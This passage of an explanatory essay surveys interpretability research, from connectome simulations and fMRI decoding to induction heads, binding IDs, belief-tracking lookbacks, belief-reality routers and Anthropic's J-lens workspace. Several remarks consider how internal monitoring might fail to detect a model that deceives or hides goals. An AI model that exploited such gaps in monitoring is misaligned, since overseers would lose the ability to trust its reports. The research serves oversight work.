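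Even if a simulation built from an animal's neural wiring behaves correctly, the wiring may not explain the behaviour. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body. They trained an artificial network to translate the output of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs, and the simulated fly walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, so the wiring can't have contained instructions for walking, and the trained network must have supplied much of what was missing.

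*Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) used the worm's wiring as a fixed network and trained only a small module to read its output. Networks of the same size with randomised connections often did better on the test tasks. This is limited evidence about the worm's wiring, because the tasks weren't things a worm needs to do and the results depended heavily on the set-up.

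The best recent result for wiring diagrams comes from the fruit fly. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated 172,433 neurons from a map of one fly's brain and nerve cord. They gave every neuron the same simple rule for firing and didn't train anything. They also used fixed rules, instead of a trained network, to connect the neurons to the senses and legs of a simulated body. The fly had to find sources of odour behind walls:

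| Version of the fly | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Wiring shuffled, with each neuron keeping its number of connections | 18% |
| Measured wiring, leg commands replayed without the senses | 2% |

The shuffled version is the important control, and it made clear that the particular pattern of connections mattered. *The digital sphinx* shows why such models need this kind of control.

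The same simulation also shows what a map can leave out. One neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump passes its signal on through a direct electrical connection. The map didn't include that connection, so the signal stopped there until the researchers added it by hand. Software that predicts each neuron's chemical signal from the images also made an important error, so a neuron that should reduce activity in part of the brain increased it instead. An odour activated 68% of the cells in the fly's centre for smell learning, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. To fix this, the researchers had to reduce one type of connection to 15% of its strength.

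A language model has none of these gaps. Its weights include the strength of every connection, its units follow rules that people wrote, and anyone who has the weights can reproduce its behaviour by running it. In that respect it is much more like the chip than the worm. That comparison is more worrying, because Jonas and Kording had a perfect simulation of the chip and their analyses still didn't explain how it worked.

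Other researchers have read content from human brains without any theory of the circuits. In 2023, Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin reconstructed the meaning of stories from fMRI, a type of scan that tracks blood flow. Three volunteers each listened to about 16 hours of stories in the scanner, and the team used the scans to model how each person's brain responds to different words. The volunteers then heard a new story. A language model suggested possible continuations, the team's model predicted the scan each would produce, and the decoder kept the continuations whose predicted scans best matched the real one.

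The decoder recovered the gist much better than the words. When one volunteer heard a speaker say that they didn't have their driver's licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about a woman who hadn't started learning to drive. The decoded text matched the story's meaning better than chance for 72 to 82% of the story, but its word error rate was above 90%. Blood flow changes so slowly that one image can reflect more than twenty words.

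The method also needed the person's cooperation. A decoder trained on one volunteer did barely better than chance on another. Even after training, volunteers could defeat it by counting in sevens, naming animals or telling themselves a different story. In 2025, Tang and Alexander Huth cut the training for a new person to about an hour by matching that person's brain responses to those of people already scanned, but the decoder still failed if the person resisted. The same year, researchers at Meta reported more exact results from magnetic recordings of people's brains as they typed sentences. Their decoder got about a third of the characters wrong on average, and a fifth for the best participants.

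The work with volunteers had two advantages over the work with worms, so comparing them is not enough to conclude that content is easy and machinery is hard. The volunteers could listen to stories whose words the researchers already knew, which no worm can do, and the gist of a sentence is easier to get than a prediction of everything an animal will do. A fairer comparison uses the same animal for both. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) describes a model that predicts a worm's movements from recordings of its neurons, although each experiment captured only some of them. The model treats the neurons as independent of one another once the worm's behaviour is known, so it leaves out how they influence each other. For this worm too, researchers could predict movement from neural activity without explaining the circuit that produced it.

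None of these decoders would be enough to detect lying. Tang's decoder could recover a story that a volunteer heard, but it could not show whether the volunteer believed it. Volunteers could also block the decoder by thinking about something else, so failing to find a thought was poor evidence that the thought was absent.

### Explaining a mind by how it learned

If the trained network is so hard to explain, perhaps researchers should explain how training produced it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The code specifies the architecture, the training objective and the learning rule that adjusts the weights. People can understand all three, teach them and make useful changes to them. But nobody can explain in the same way how the trained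 network, with its millions of weights, tells a cat from a dog.

Lillicrap and Kording argue that this failure may not be temporary. A person can play perfect noughts and crosses by following three rules, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, because a player who learns any one rule still has a great deal to learn. They expect general intelligence to be at least as hard to compress. Much of what people know consists of unrelated facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. No short formula would produce those facts, so any working description of a mind that knows them has to be long.

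They think the same is true of brains, and suggest that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. They reject the popular comparison of brains to gases, which people can describe by temperature and pressure without tracking each atom. Atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of what happened to them, but each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

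The argument is convincing for a complete description, but a researcher may not need one. A network can store millions of facts and still use only a few procedures to look them up. The filter heads in Llama work on many lists, and describing them doesn't require cataloguing the facts about fruit that Llama stores. Some networks are also simpler than their size suggests. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) includes a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose connections keep all its activity within six dimensions. That network was far simpler than a language model, but it shows that the number of neurons alone doesn't determine how long an explanation has to be.

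The larger problem is that the proposal leaves out what a particular mind has learned. Two companies could use the same architecture, objective and learning rule on different data and get models with different beliefs. Even someone who also had all the data would usually have to run the training to find out what the model learned. Nearly every language model is first trained to predict the next word, so knowing that objective doesn't help identify which models will later deceive people. Knowing the training recipe might help developers prevent a bad goal, but it wouldn't show them whether a particular model has one or what it is thinking about now.

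Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has a related theory, which another AI researcher describes in the magazine Asterisk. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts out knowing very little and builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and evolution fixed most of its rules. It sends out the rewards and other signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns to do.

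Byrnes goes further than Lillicrap and Kording by trying to say what the brain's objective is and how it connects to ideas that genes can't specify in advance. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire may feel ashamed, but the hypothalamus has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes suggests that circuits called Thought Assessors solve this problem by using signals from the learning subsystem to predict which reactions the steering subsystem is about to trigger, such as crying, laughing or fleeing. Connections that improve the predictions grow stronger, so over time the thought of an admired scientist can trigger an inborn reaction.

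Some findings fit Byrnes's theory. A 2023 study of mice found that a disproportionate number of the brain's distinct cell types were in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we'd expect if evolution put most of its detailed instructions there. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird is trying to copy, so the reward depends on something the bird has learned. But these findings would also fit other theories in which inborn rewards guide learning, and Byrnes's theory is "far from validated in its details", according to the *Asterisk* article.

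A fixed training signal can become attached to concepts that its designers never chose, which is useful to know when looking for a model's goals. The comparison between brains and current language models is loose, since developers normally apply the training signal before release, while a person's steering subsystem keeps working for life. Byrnes also expects future AI to be built more like a brain than today's language models are.

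Even if the theory is right, it describes only rules that people share. It might explain why most of us care what others think, but not whose opinion matters to a particular person, because that depends on which connections their Thought Assessors have learned. It also couldn't show whether that person is hiding shame at a given moment, which a researcher would have to find out from their brain activity at that moment.

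## Mechanisms that route any content: copying, binding and belief

Language models contain parts that do the same job on any subject, just as the transistors in Jonas and Kording's chip do the same job whichever game is running. Researchers can find some of these parts by giving a model text that has no subject.

### Copying what came next last time

Suppose a text consists of made-up words:

> wug dax fep lorp wug …

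A sensible guess for the next word is "dax", because it followed "wug" earlier. Nothing the model knows about the world can help it here. Two attention heads in different layers can make the prediction together:

1. At every position, a *previous-token head* copies the word just before it. The residual stream at "dax" then holds both "dax" and a record that the previous word was "wug".
2. At the second "wug", an *induction head* in a later layer searches for a position whose record matches the current word. It finds "dax".
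3. The induction head copies "dax" to the current position, which raises its score as the next word.

The formula for attention scores shows why the particular words don't matter. Write w(dax) for the vector that stands for "dax", and p(wug) for the record that the previous word was "wug". The stream at "dax" is roughly x₂ = w(dax) + p(wug), and the stream at the final "wug" contains w(wug). The raw score between the two positions is then

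x₅ᵀ A x₂ = w(wug)ᵀ A p(wug) + other terms

Training sets the matrix A so that this term is large whenever the word and the record match. This matching rule is stored in the weights and applied to the words represented in the activations.

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in 2021 in two-layer models without feed-forward layers. As expected, one-layer models had none, because an induction head needs the output of an earlier layer. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied 34 models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They defined an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and it must raise that token's score. A head can't pass this test by memorizing common phrases, because the tokens are random.

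Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text without any change to its weights. They measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, in-context learning suddenly improves a lot, and induction heads form during the same short period. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement also happened at that time. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but for large models the evidence was mostly correlational.

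More recent experiments give causal evidence for somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes setting the output of every induction head to zero while models learned to predict artificial sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance, so it probably had another way to do part of the task.

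### The same heads in different tasks

Induction heads are simple, but a model could still need a separate circuit for each more complicated task, in which case explaining one circuit would reveal little about the rest of the model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested this in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* by comparing two tasks in GPT2-Medium, a small OpenAI model.

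In the names task, the text mentions Matthew and Robert, then continues "Robert gave a ring to…", and the model should answer "Matthew". Some heads detect that "Robert" appears twice. Inhibition heads then make later heads attend less to that name, and mover heads copy the other name. In the colours task, the text lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Again, some heads detect that the object in the question appeared before, and mover heads copy the answer. The main difference is the middle step, where content-gathering heads bring forward information about the right object.

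Merullo and colleagues compared the most important 2% of heads for each of two tasks and found that the tasks shared 25 of 32, or 78%. Most of the heads are therefore reused, at least for these two tasks.

They also used the names circuit to correct GPT2-Medium's errors on the colours task. The model always named one of the three colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours. The researchers forced three of these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes, and the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the names circuit. This is good evidence that later heads respond to the inhibition signal in the same way in both tasks, though it isn't a practical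 way to improve a model, since the researchers had to know which colours were wrong.

However, Merullo and colleagues point out that GPT-2's circuit for comparing two numbers shares essentially no heads with its circuit for names. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews the evidence and advises against assuming either that components will be reused in a new setting or that they won't.

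A model's behaviour doesn't show which mechanism it uses. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models only on a symbolic version of the names task. A model with one layer and two attention heads solved it perfectly, without the longer chain of steps that GPT-2 uses. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated because they have to serve many tasks.

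### Working with roles instead of words

An induction head can't solve this puzzle by matching words, because no word in the last line has appeared before:

> wug dax wug
> fep lorp fep
> zim pell …

The answer is "zim", because the third word in each line repeats the first. Psychologists have used puzzles like this to argue that people, including babies, manipulate abstract symbols. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave them to Llama3-70B with words drawn at random from its vocabulary, and it got 95% right. They found three groups of heads that seem to solve it in sequence:

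- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, compare the third word of each line with the two before it. They output the role of the word it matches, such as "first in the line", and mostly leave out the word itself.
- **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, look at the roles in the earlier lines and predict the role that should come next.
- **Retrieval heads**, in late layers, find the word in the current line that has this role and copy it.

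To separate roles from words, the researchers compared the puzzle with one in which the third word repeats the second:

> dax wug wug
> lorp fep fep
> pell zim …

The answer is again "zim", and the third word of each complete line is the same as before, but its role has changed. If the early heads passed on words, inserting their activations from this puzzle into the original one should make no difference. But the insertion pushed the model towards "pell", which is not the answer to either puzzle. This is expected if the inserted activations mean "repeat the second word", because "pell" is the second word of the original puzzle's last line.

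When Yang and colleagues removed the most important heads of any of the three kinds, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to remove nearly all the unimportant heads in the same layers to get the same effect.

A head's symbolic induction score barely correlated with its ordinary induction score (r = 0.13), but it correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with the head's contribution to function vectors, the activations that Todd and colleagues used to trigger a task. This fits the idea of control state, since the predicted role determines which word the model should fetch without specifying the word itself.

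The roles aren't perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups of heads still contain some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be why models, like people, sometimes reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch on this kind of puzzle also develop symbol abstraction heads, so the mechanism doesn't depend on training on a large part of the internet.

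### Labels for the coin and the box

In the text from the beginning, "The key is in the red box. The coin is in the blue box", the model also has to keep track of which colour goes with which item. If the activations only recorded that the text contains a key, a coin, red and blue, the model couldn't tell this text from one with the boxes swapped. Researchers call this the binding problem.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models solve it by adding a label to both members of a pair. They call the label a binding ID. For the coin, this would look like

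activation at "coin" = f(coin) + b₂

activation at "blue" = g(blue) + c₂

Here f and g give the vectors for the words themselves, and b₂ and c₂ are the two forms of the label for pair 2. To answer a question about the coin, the model searches for the colour whose label matches the coin's.

They tested this in LLaMA-30B with texts in which one person lives in the capital of France and another in the capital of Thailand. They averaged over 500 samples to estimate the difference between the labels for the two pairs. Then they added this difference to one country's activation and subtracted it from the other's, which swapped the labels without changing the countries. The table gives how often the model still answered according to the original text:

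| Change to the activations | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's labels | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Swap both, using random vectors of the same size | 97% | 100% |

The fourth row is the most convincing. Each of the two changes reverses the answers on its own, but making both restores the original answers, which is hard to explain if the changes merely damage the activations.

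The labels also work across topics. In a version with three people, the researchers replaced the labels with others from the same task or from different tasks. Accuracy was 88% with labels from the same task, 80% with labels from a task about fruit and 71% with labels from one about coloured shapes, where chance is about 33%. It was only 47% with labels from a task with longer answers, taken from biographies. Every sufficiently large model they tested in the LLaMA and Pythia families used binding IDs, but they also found a question-answering task in which the model bound the pairs differently.

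Later research found that these labels often record order, such as "second item". *Mixing Mechanisms*, a study of nine models and ten tasks, reports that in longer lists order is still a good guide to items near the start or end of the text but becomes unreliable in the middle. There, models rely more on two other signals, one based on the paired item itself and one that points directly to the answer. An explanation based only on order labels would work for the coin and the key but could fail for the tenth item in a list of twenty.

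### Following a pointer to a belief

A model needs the same kind of tracking to follow a story in which people know different things. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using 80 short stories about which it answered questions correctly. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question might be what Carla believes the cup contains.

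They found that the model repeatedly uses a procedure they call a lookback, which resembles the way a computer program follows a pointer to a place in memory. It has three parts:

- The **payload** is the information that the model will need later.
- The **address** is a label stored next to the payload.
- The **pointer** is a copy of the same label at the position where the model needs the information.

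In a lookback, the model copies one label to both the place that stores the information (the address) and the place that needs it (the pointer). An attention head matches the pointer to the address and brings the stored information, or payload, forward. The model reads a story before the question at the end, so it makes sense to label information as it reads and fetch it only when a question requires it. An induction head also finds a match and copies something, but it compares the current word with a record left beside an earlier one, rather than matching two copies of a label.

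To answer the question about Carla, the model first uses the order labels for Carla and the cup to look up the label for "second drink". It then uses that label to look up "coffee". Prakash and colleagues tested the last step with a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They copied the activation at the final position of this story into the same position of the original one:

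| Layers where they copied the activation | Answer in the original story |
|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | Beer |
| After 56 | Tea |

Copying the activation at the late layers makes the model answer "tea", as expected, because the activation there already contains the answer to the second story. Copying it at the middle layers produces "beer", which isn't the answer to either story. The activation there seems to mean "first drink", which is tea in the second story but beer in the original. The pointer is therefore separate from the value it leads to, and the model doesn't fetch the value until somewhere between layers 52 and 56.

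If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model should also be able to answer questions about what Bob believes about the cup. It seems to use another lookback for this. Copying activations from such a story changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. In layers 24 to 31, this worked only when the researchers copied activations at both the sentence about who can see whom and the positions after it, as expected if a pointer there has to match an address. They aren't sure what this lookback's payload is, because stories with two characters leave more than one possibility.

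Similar mechanisms appeared in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, so they aren't specific to one model. But the tests were narrow and covered only stories that the models got right.

### Whose view the answer gives

None of the stories so far had a character who was wrong about something the text had just stated. Suppose a story says a cup is red, but Anna believes it is blue. A capable model answers "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked the cup's color, so something inside it must keep the belief and the fact separate. It could store beliefs and facts in different places, or store both in the same way and choose between them when it answers.

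Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found evidence for the second arrangement in the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 model families. They used distributed alignment search, which keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for a few directions in activation space such that swapping only those directions between two runs changes the answer as intended.

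Steele and colleagues first looked for directions that control what the model says Anna believes. Swapping these directions at the colour word between a text with a blue cup and one with a green cup would change the answer about Anna from "blue" to "green". The swap changed answers about reality almost as much, which suggests that the directions are not specific to beliefs. They therefore call the directions a value slot, a shared format for storing an attributed value whoever it belongs to. In Qwen2.5-14B, the result was nearly the same when they replaced colours with materials.

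Next, they looked at the final position of the question, where the model selects whose view to give. They copied a few learned directions from a different text, in which someone believes that another object is green, into a question that the model would normally answer with the cup's real colour, red. The answer should become "green" if these directions carried a colour, and "blue", which is what Anna believes about the cup, if they carried an instruction to use someone's belief. It became "blue" every time. Directions taken from a text about reality likewise changed an answer about Anna's belief to "red". The researchers call each set of directions a router.

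| Model | Effect of the belief value slot on answers about reality | Answers that the correct router switched | Largest effect of the wrong router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | 100% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 100% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87% | 100% | 1% |

(The first column of results compares the value slot's effect on answers about reality with its effect on answers about belief. The last column compares the wrong router with the correct one.)

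The routers for belief and reality are therefore largely separate. Before testing Mistral and OLMo-2, the researchers decided to count the routers as separate only if each did less than 30% of the other's job. The highest figure in any Qwen model was 28%.

Because swaps can work through directions that a model doesn't normally use, Steele and colleagues also removed each router from ordinary runs without inserting anything. In OLMo-2, accuracy fell from 96% to zero on questions about belief and from 100% to 2% on questions about reality. Removing the wrong router or random directions had almost no effect. These results are much better evidence than the swaps alone that the model uses the routers, though Steele and colleagues tested only two models this way.

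They also compared beliefs stated in the text with beliefs the model has to work out. For example, a text might say that Anna saw Ben paint the cup blue but missed him repainting it red. Changing what the character saw changed the answer in about 99% of these cases, but had little or no effect when the text stated the belief. Both kinds of belief still end up in largely the same value slot. Lookbacks of the kind Prakash and colleagues found could explain how the model works out the unstated beliefs.

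The value slot doesn't contain everything the model records about a colour. In one Qwen model, a simple probe at the colour word classified perfectly whether the colour came from the sentence about Anna or the sentence about reality, but the directions that control the answer don't depend on this information. The swaps show that the model chooses between belief and reality later, although a researcher who had only trained the probe would probably have concluded that the model separates them at the colour word.

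There are other reasons for caution. The texts came from a few templates, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models were accurate enough to study on only one of five samples, though the 14-billion-parameter model was accurate enough on all five. In a control test, inserting the belief router into a question already about belief should have changed nothing, but in Qwen it partly disrupted the answer. The researchers think this happened because the inserted activations differed slightly from those the model normally produces.

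*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a companion paper by the same team, tested whether the router for belief also handles other contexts, such as a flower that has one colour in reality and another in a painting, in the past or in a hypothetical. Directions trained to control one of these contexts also controlled the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is the effect of the trained directions on their original context, their average effect on the other contexts was 0.71, 0.73 and 0.89 in three models. The models may therefore have a general mechanism for "the value in this other context", of which belief is one example. The evidence is weaker than for belief and reality, because all three models had only about 3 billion parameters. In the belief experiments, a Qwen model of that size couldn't reliably keep belief and reality apart.

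Steele and colleagues also found that controlling what a model reports doesn't always control what it reasons with. They gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. Swapping one set of directions always changed the colour the model reported but never changed who it said should get the object. Swapping another set always changed who got the object, but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The two sets were less separate in Falcon3-3B, where swapping the directions for the reported colour changed the recipient 49% of the time. If larger models work the same way, finding the colour a model is about to report wouldn't be enough to tell which colour it is using to make a decision.

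### Testing a condition

Many instructions to a model take the form "if X, do Y, otherwise do Z". Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, studied a very simple one in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B. The model had to output "dog" if a number was greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise, and eight examples came after the rule.

They wanted to know whether the model first works out whether the condition is true and then chooses a word, or does both at once. They ran the model on a number above 5, so that its answer was "dog", and inserted activations at the final position from three other runs. Some of those runs used a reversed rule, under which a number above 5 gives "cat". These are the results for Gemma-3-4B in English:

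| Run that supplied the activation | Its own answer | Answer after inserting it at layer 22 | Answer after inserting it at layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule, number not above 5 | Cat | Cat | Cat |
| Reversed rule, number above 5 | Cat | Dog | Cat |
| Reversed rule, number not above 5 | Dog | Cat | Dog |

At layer 22, the inserted activation works like a signal that the condition is true or false, and the original run applies its own rule to that signal. This is clearest in the last row, where both runs would have answered "dog" but combining them gives "cat". One layer later, the activation carries the answer word instead. In the other two models, the change from condition to answer is more gradual.

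Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated the test in six languages, including Tamil and Sinhala, for a total of 18 combinations of model and language. All but one met the standard they had set in advance. The exception narrowly missed it at the layer their procedure selected but passed at a nearby layer. In Gemma-3-4B, they also found the same kind of state for other conditions, such as whether a letter is a vowel. Machinery that evaluates conditions therefore seems to produce a common signal for "true" or "false".

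They didn't find equally general machinery for turning that signal into a word. The directions they trained to switch the answer between "dog" and "cat" worked on every new example, but at most 1.3% of the time when the possible answers were "fox" and "owl". In Gemma-3-4B, the same directions worked when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese and the answers were still "dog" and "cat", so they depended on the answer words and not on the language of the rule. Without the test on new words, all three models would have seemed to contain a general router.

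This is compatible with the results on belief because the two teams use "route" for different steps. In the belief experiments, the router determines which value the model should use, and the original run supplies the value. The signal for "true" or "false" does a similar job here. The step that failed to transfer comes later, closer to the choice of a particular word. Even so, Steele and colleagues tested their routers mainly on colours, so testing them on a completely different set of answers would be useful.

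### Same values, different answers

If a model reads a story about Anna's cup and then a question, its activations for the story are the same whether the question is about Anna's belief or about reality, because attention heads can't read later positions. A researcher who looked only at those activations could recover both colours, and even which one Anna believes and which is real, but couldn't tell which the model would give, because that depends on the control state at the question.

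By the time a researcher can read the answer at the final position, the model has nearly finished. In Llama-3-70B, the pointer appeared there almost twenty layers before the drink did. In those layers, two runs could have identical stored drinks but differ in which one the model was about to fetch. An honest answer and a lie might differ in the same way, although none of these models was lying.

It isn't clear how far these mechanisms extend beyond short texts with a few items and one-word answers. When Steele and colleagues put two objects in a text, a probe at a later mention of one object only slightly favoured that object's colours over the other's. After about sixteen sentences of filler, even that difference disappeared. They think the model retrieves the colour from the original sentence when it has to produce one, so it may not carry the pairing forward at all. In a long conversation,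 a monitor might therefore find no trace of who believes what until a question makes the model look it up.

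## A shared workspace inside language models

Researchers found the mechanisms for copying, binding and belief using tests that each involved one kind of puzzle. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a more general mechanism. They argue that Claude models keep a small part of their activations in a common format that many other parts of the model can read and write, and they offer a way to read it in words. The format and the wiring that supports it would be machinery, while the information they carry on a particular run would mostly be content.

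The idea comes from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A person becomes conscious of a piece of information when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all the processors. The person can then talk about it, hold it in mind, and use it in a new task. The workspace holds very little at once, so pieces of information compete to enter it. Not every neuroscientist accepts the theory. "Conscious" has a functional meaning here, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a model feels anything.

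### Reading what a model is disposed to say

People can usually put a conscious thought into words, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal states that a model could put into words if the occasion arose. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates how a small change to an activation would change what the model says, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

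Jₗ = E[ ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t) ], with t′ ≥ t

Here hₗ(t) is the residual stream vector at layer ℓ and text position t, and h_final(t′) is the vector after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final vector moves when someone nudges each number in the earlier one. E is the average over positions and over a thousand samples of ordinary text. This gives one fixed matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by the matrix and then treat the result as if it had come out of the last layer:

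lens(hₗ) = softmax( W_U · norm( Jₗ hₗ ) )

The norm step rescales the vector. W_U is the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token. Sorting the scores produces a list of words. Each word has its own direction at each layer.

The averaging matters because a state's effect in any single context combines a general tendency with a use specific to that context. In a question about legs, a state that represents a spider makes the model more likely to output "eight". In a story about an old house, the same state might make "cobweb" more likely. These effects differ from text to text, so averaging should largely cancel them out and leave the tendency to output "spider".

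An older tool, the logit lens, skips the matrix Jₗ and applies W_U directly, which works well in late layers but gives mostly noise in early ones. Another, the tuned lens, trains a matrix for each layer to predict the model's final output. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, the tuned lens showed "red" from early on, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited from an outside researcher, suggests that this is because a trained predictor learns everything that usually follows from a state, including results the model hasn't computed yet. The J-lens uses the effect of a nudge too small to set off those later calculations, so its output depends more on what is in the activation now.

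A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its residual stream, so combining enough J-lens directions could probably produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space part of an activation as the closest match they can build by adding up a few J-lens directions, usually 25 at most, in positive amounts. The rest of the activation is outside the J-space.

### From spider to ant

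Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" isn't in the question or the answer, but the J-lens shows it in the middle layers. To find out whether the model uses this state, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for "ant". Suppose an activation h contains an amount a of the spider direction s and an amount b of the ant direction n. They changed it to

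h′ = h + (a − b)(n − s)

If a is 5 and b is 1, this removes four units of spider and adds four units of ant, which swaps the two amounts and changes nothing else. They did this at every position in the text, and the model answered "6".

They then tried 50 two-step questions of this kind, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The swap changed the model's top answer to the one that fits the replacement in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

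Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answers directly, as expected if the model identifies the animal first and then looks up its number of legs. If the spider direction contained some of the direction for "8", which would make these results much weaker evidence, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The review considers a subtler alternative, in which a model names the capital of the country that makes champagne without representing France as a separate step. It could combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" to get Paris. The difference in depth counts against this explanation for Claude too. However, when the reviewer repeated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, swapping the country and swapping the answer worked about equally well on some prompts, so the order of the two steps is less certain for that model.

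Arithmetic gives clearer evidence that intermediate steps appear in order. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the J-lens list first, then 42 and finally 49 in later layers. Patching experiments confirmed that the same depths mattered for the calculation. The J-space can also hold a plan. Sonnet 4.5 was going to finish a couplet with "the coming fight", and "fight" was already in the J-lens at the start of the line. After the researchers swapped it for "light", the line ended with "the morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

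The J-lens can detect control state, which affects what the model does next. In one experiment, researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, told it that the last result had made it happy or sad, and asked it to choose again with a single letter. The J-lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy result and "switch" after a sad one, although the prompt mentioned both strategies. Swapping these states between the two prompts reversed the choice each time. Monitoring for words like "switch" can therefore provide some information about how the model will choose, as well as what the prompt is about.

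### A small share with a large effect

Like any patch, a J-lens swap might work through a state that the model doesn't normally use. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues found each concept's direction without the J-lens, by averaging the model's activations on prompts about the concept. They then split this direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. When the prompt was "Tell me about" followed by the concept, the J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance.

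They used these parts in two kinds of swap. In the first, the model silently thought of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. In the second, it answered two-step questions. The concept directions for the second swap came from a different set of prompts, and their J-space part made up 10 to 15% of the variance.

| Task | Swapping the J-space part | Swapping the remainder | Swapping the remainder with the J-space held fixed |
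|---|---|---|---|
| Name the item | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answer a two-step question | 61% | 28% | 6% |

(The first row counts swaps that put the new item among the model's five likeliest answers. The second counts swaps that made the matching answer the likeliest.)

The last column gives results when the researchers also kept the concept's J-lens directions at their original values, so the model couldn't rebuild the swapped concept in those directions. The remainder then had almost no effect, so most of its earlier effect must have passed through the J-space.

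The first row results partly from how the J-lens works, since the lens selects directions for their effect on words. The second row is better evidence for a workspace, because the swapped concept never appears in the model's answer and the model has to use it to find something else.

A state can also be available for report without making the model mention it immediately. In another test, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and they added the direction for "lightning" while it read this message. The model didn't say "lightning" until the point in its reply where it had to name the thought.

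Models can control the J-space to some extent. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the J-lens as it wrote. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". Telling a model to ignore something kept it out of the J-space less effectively than not mentioning it, and "don't think about" worked even less well. People have the same difficulty when they try not to think of a white bear.

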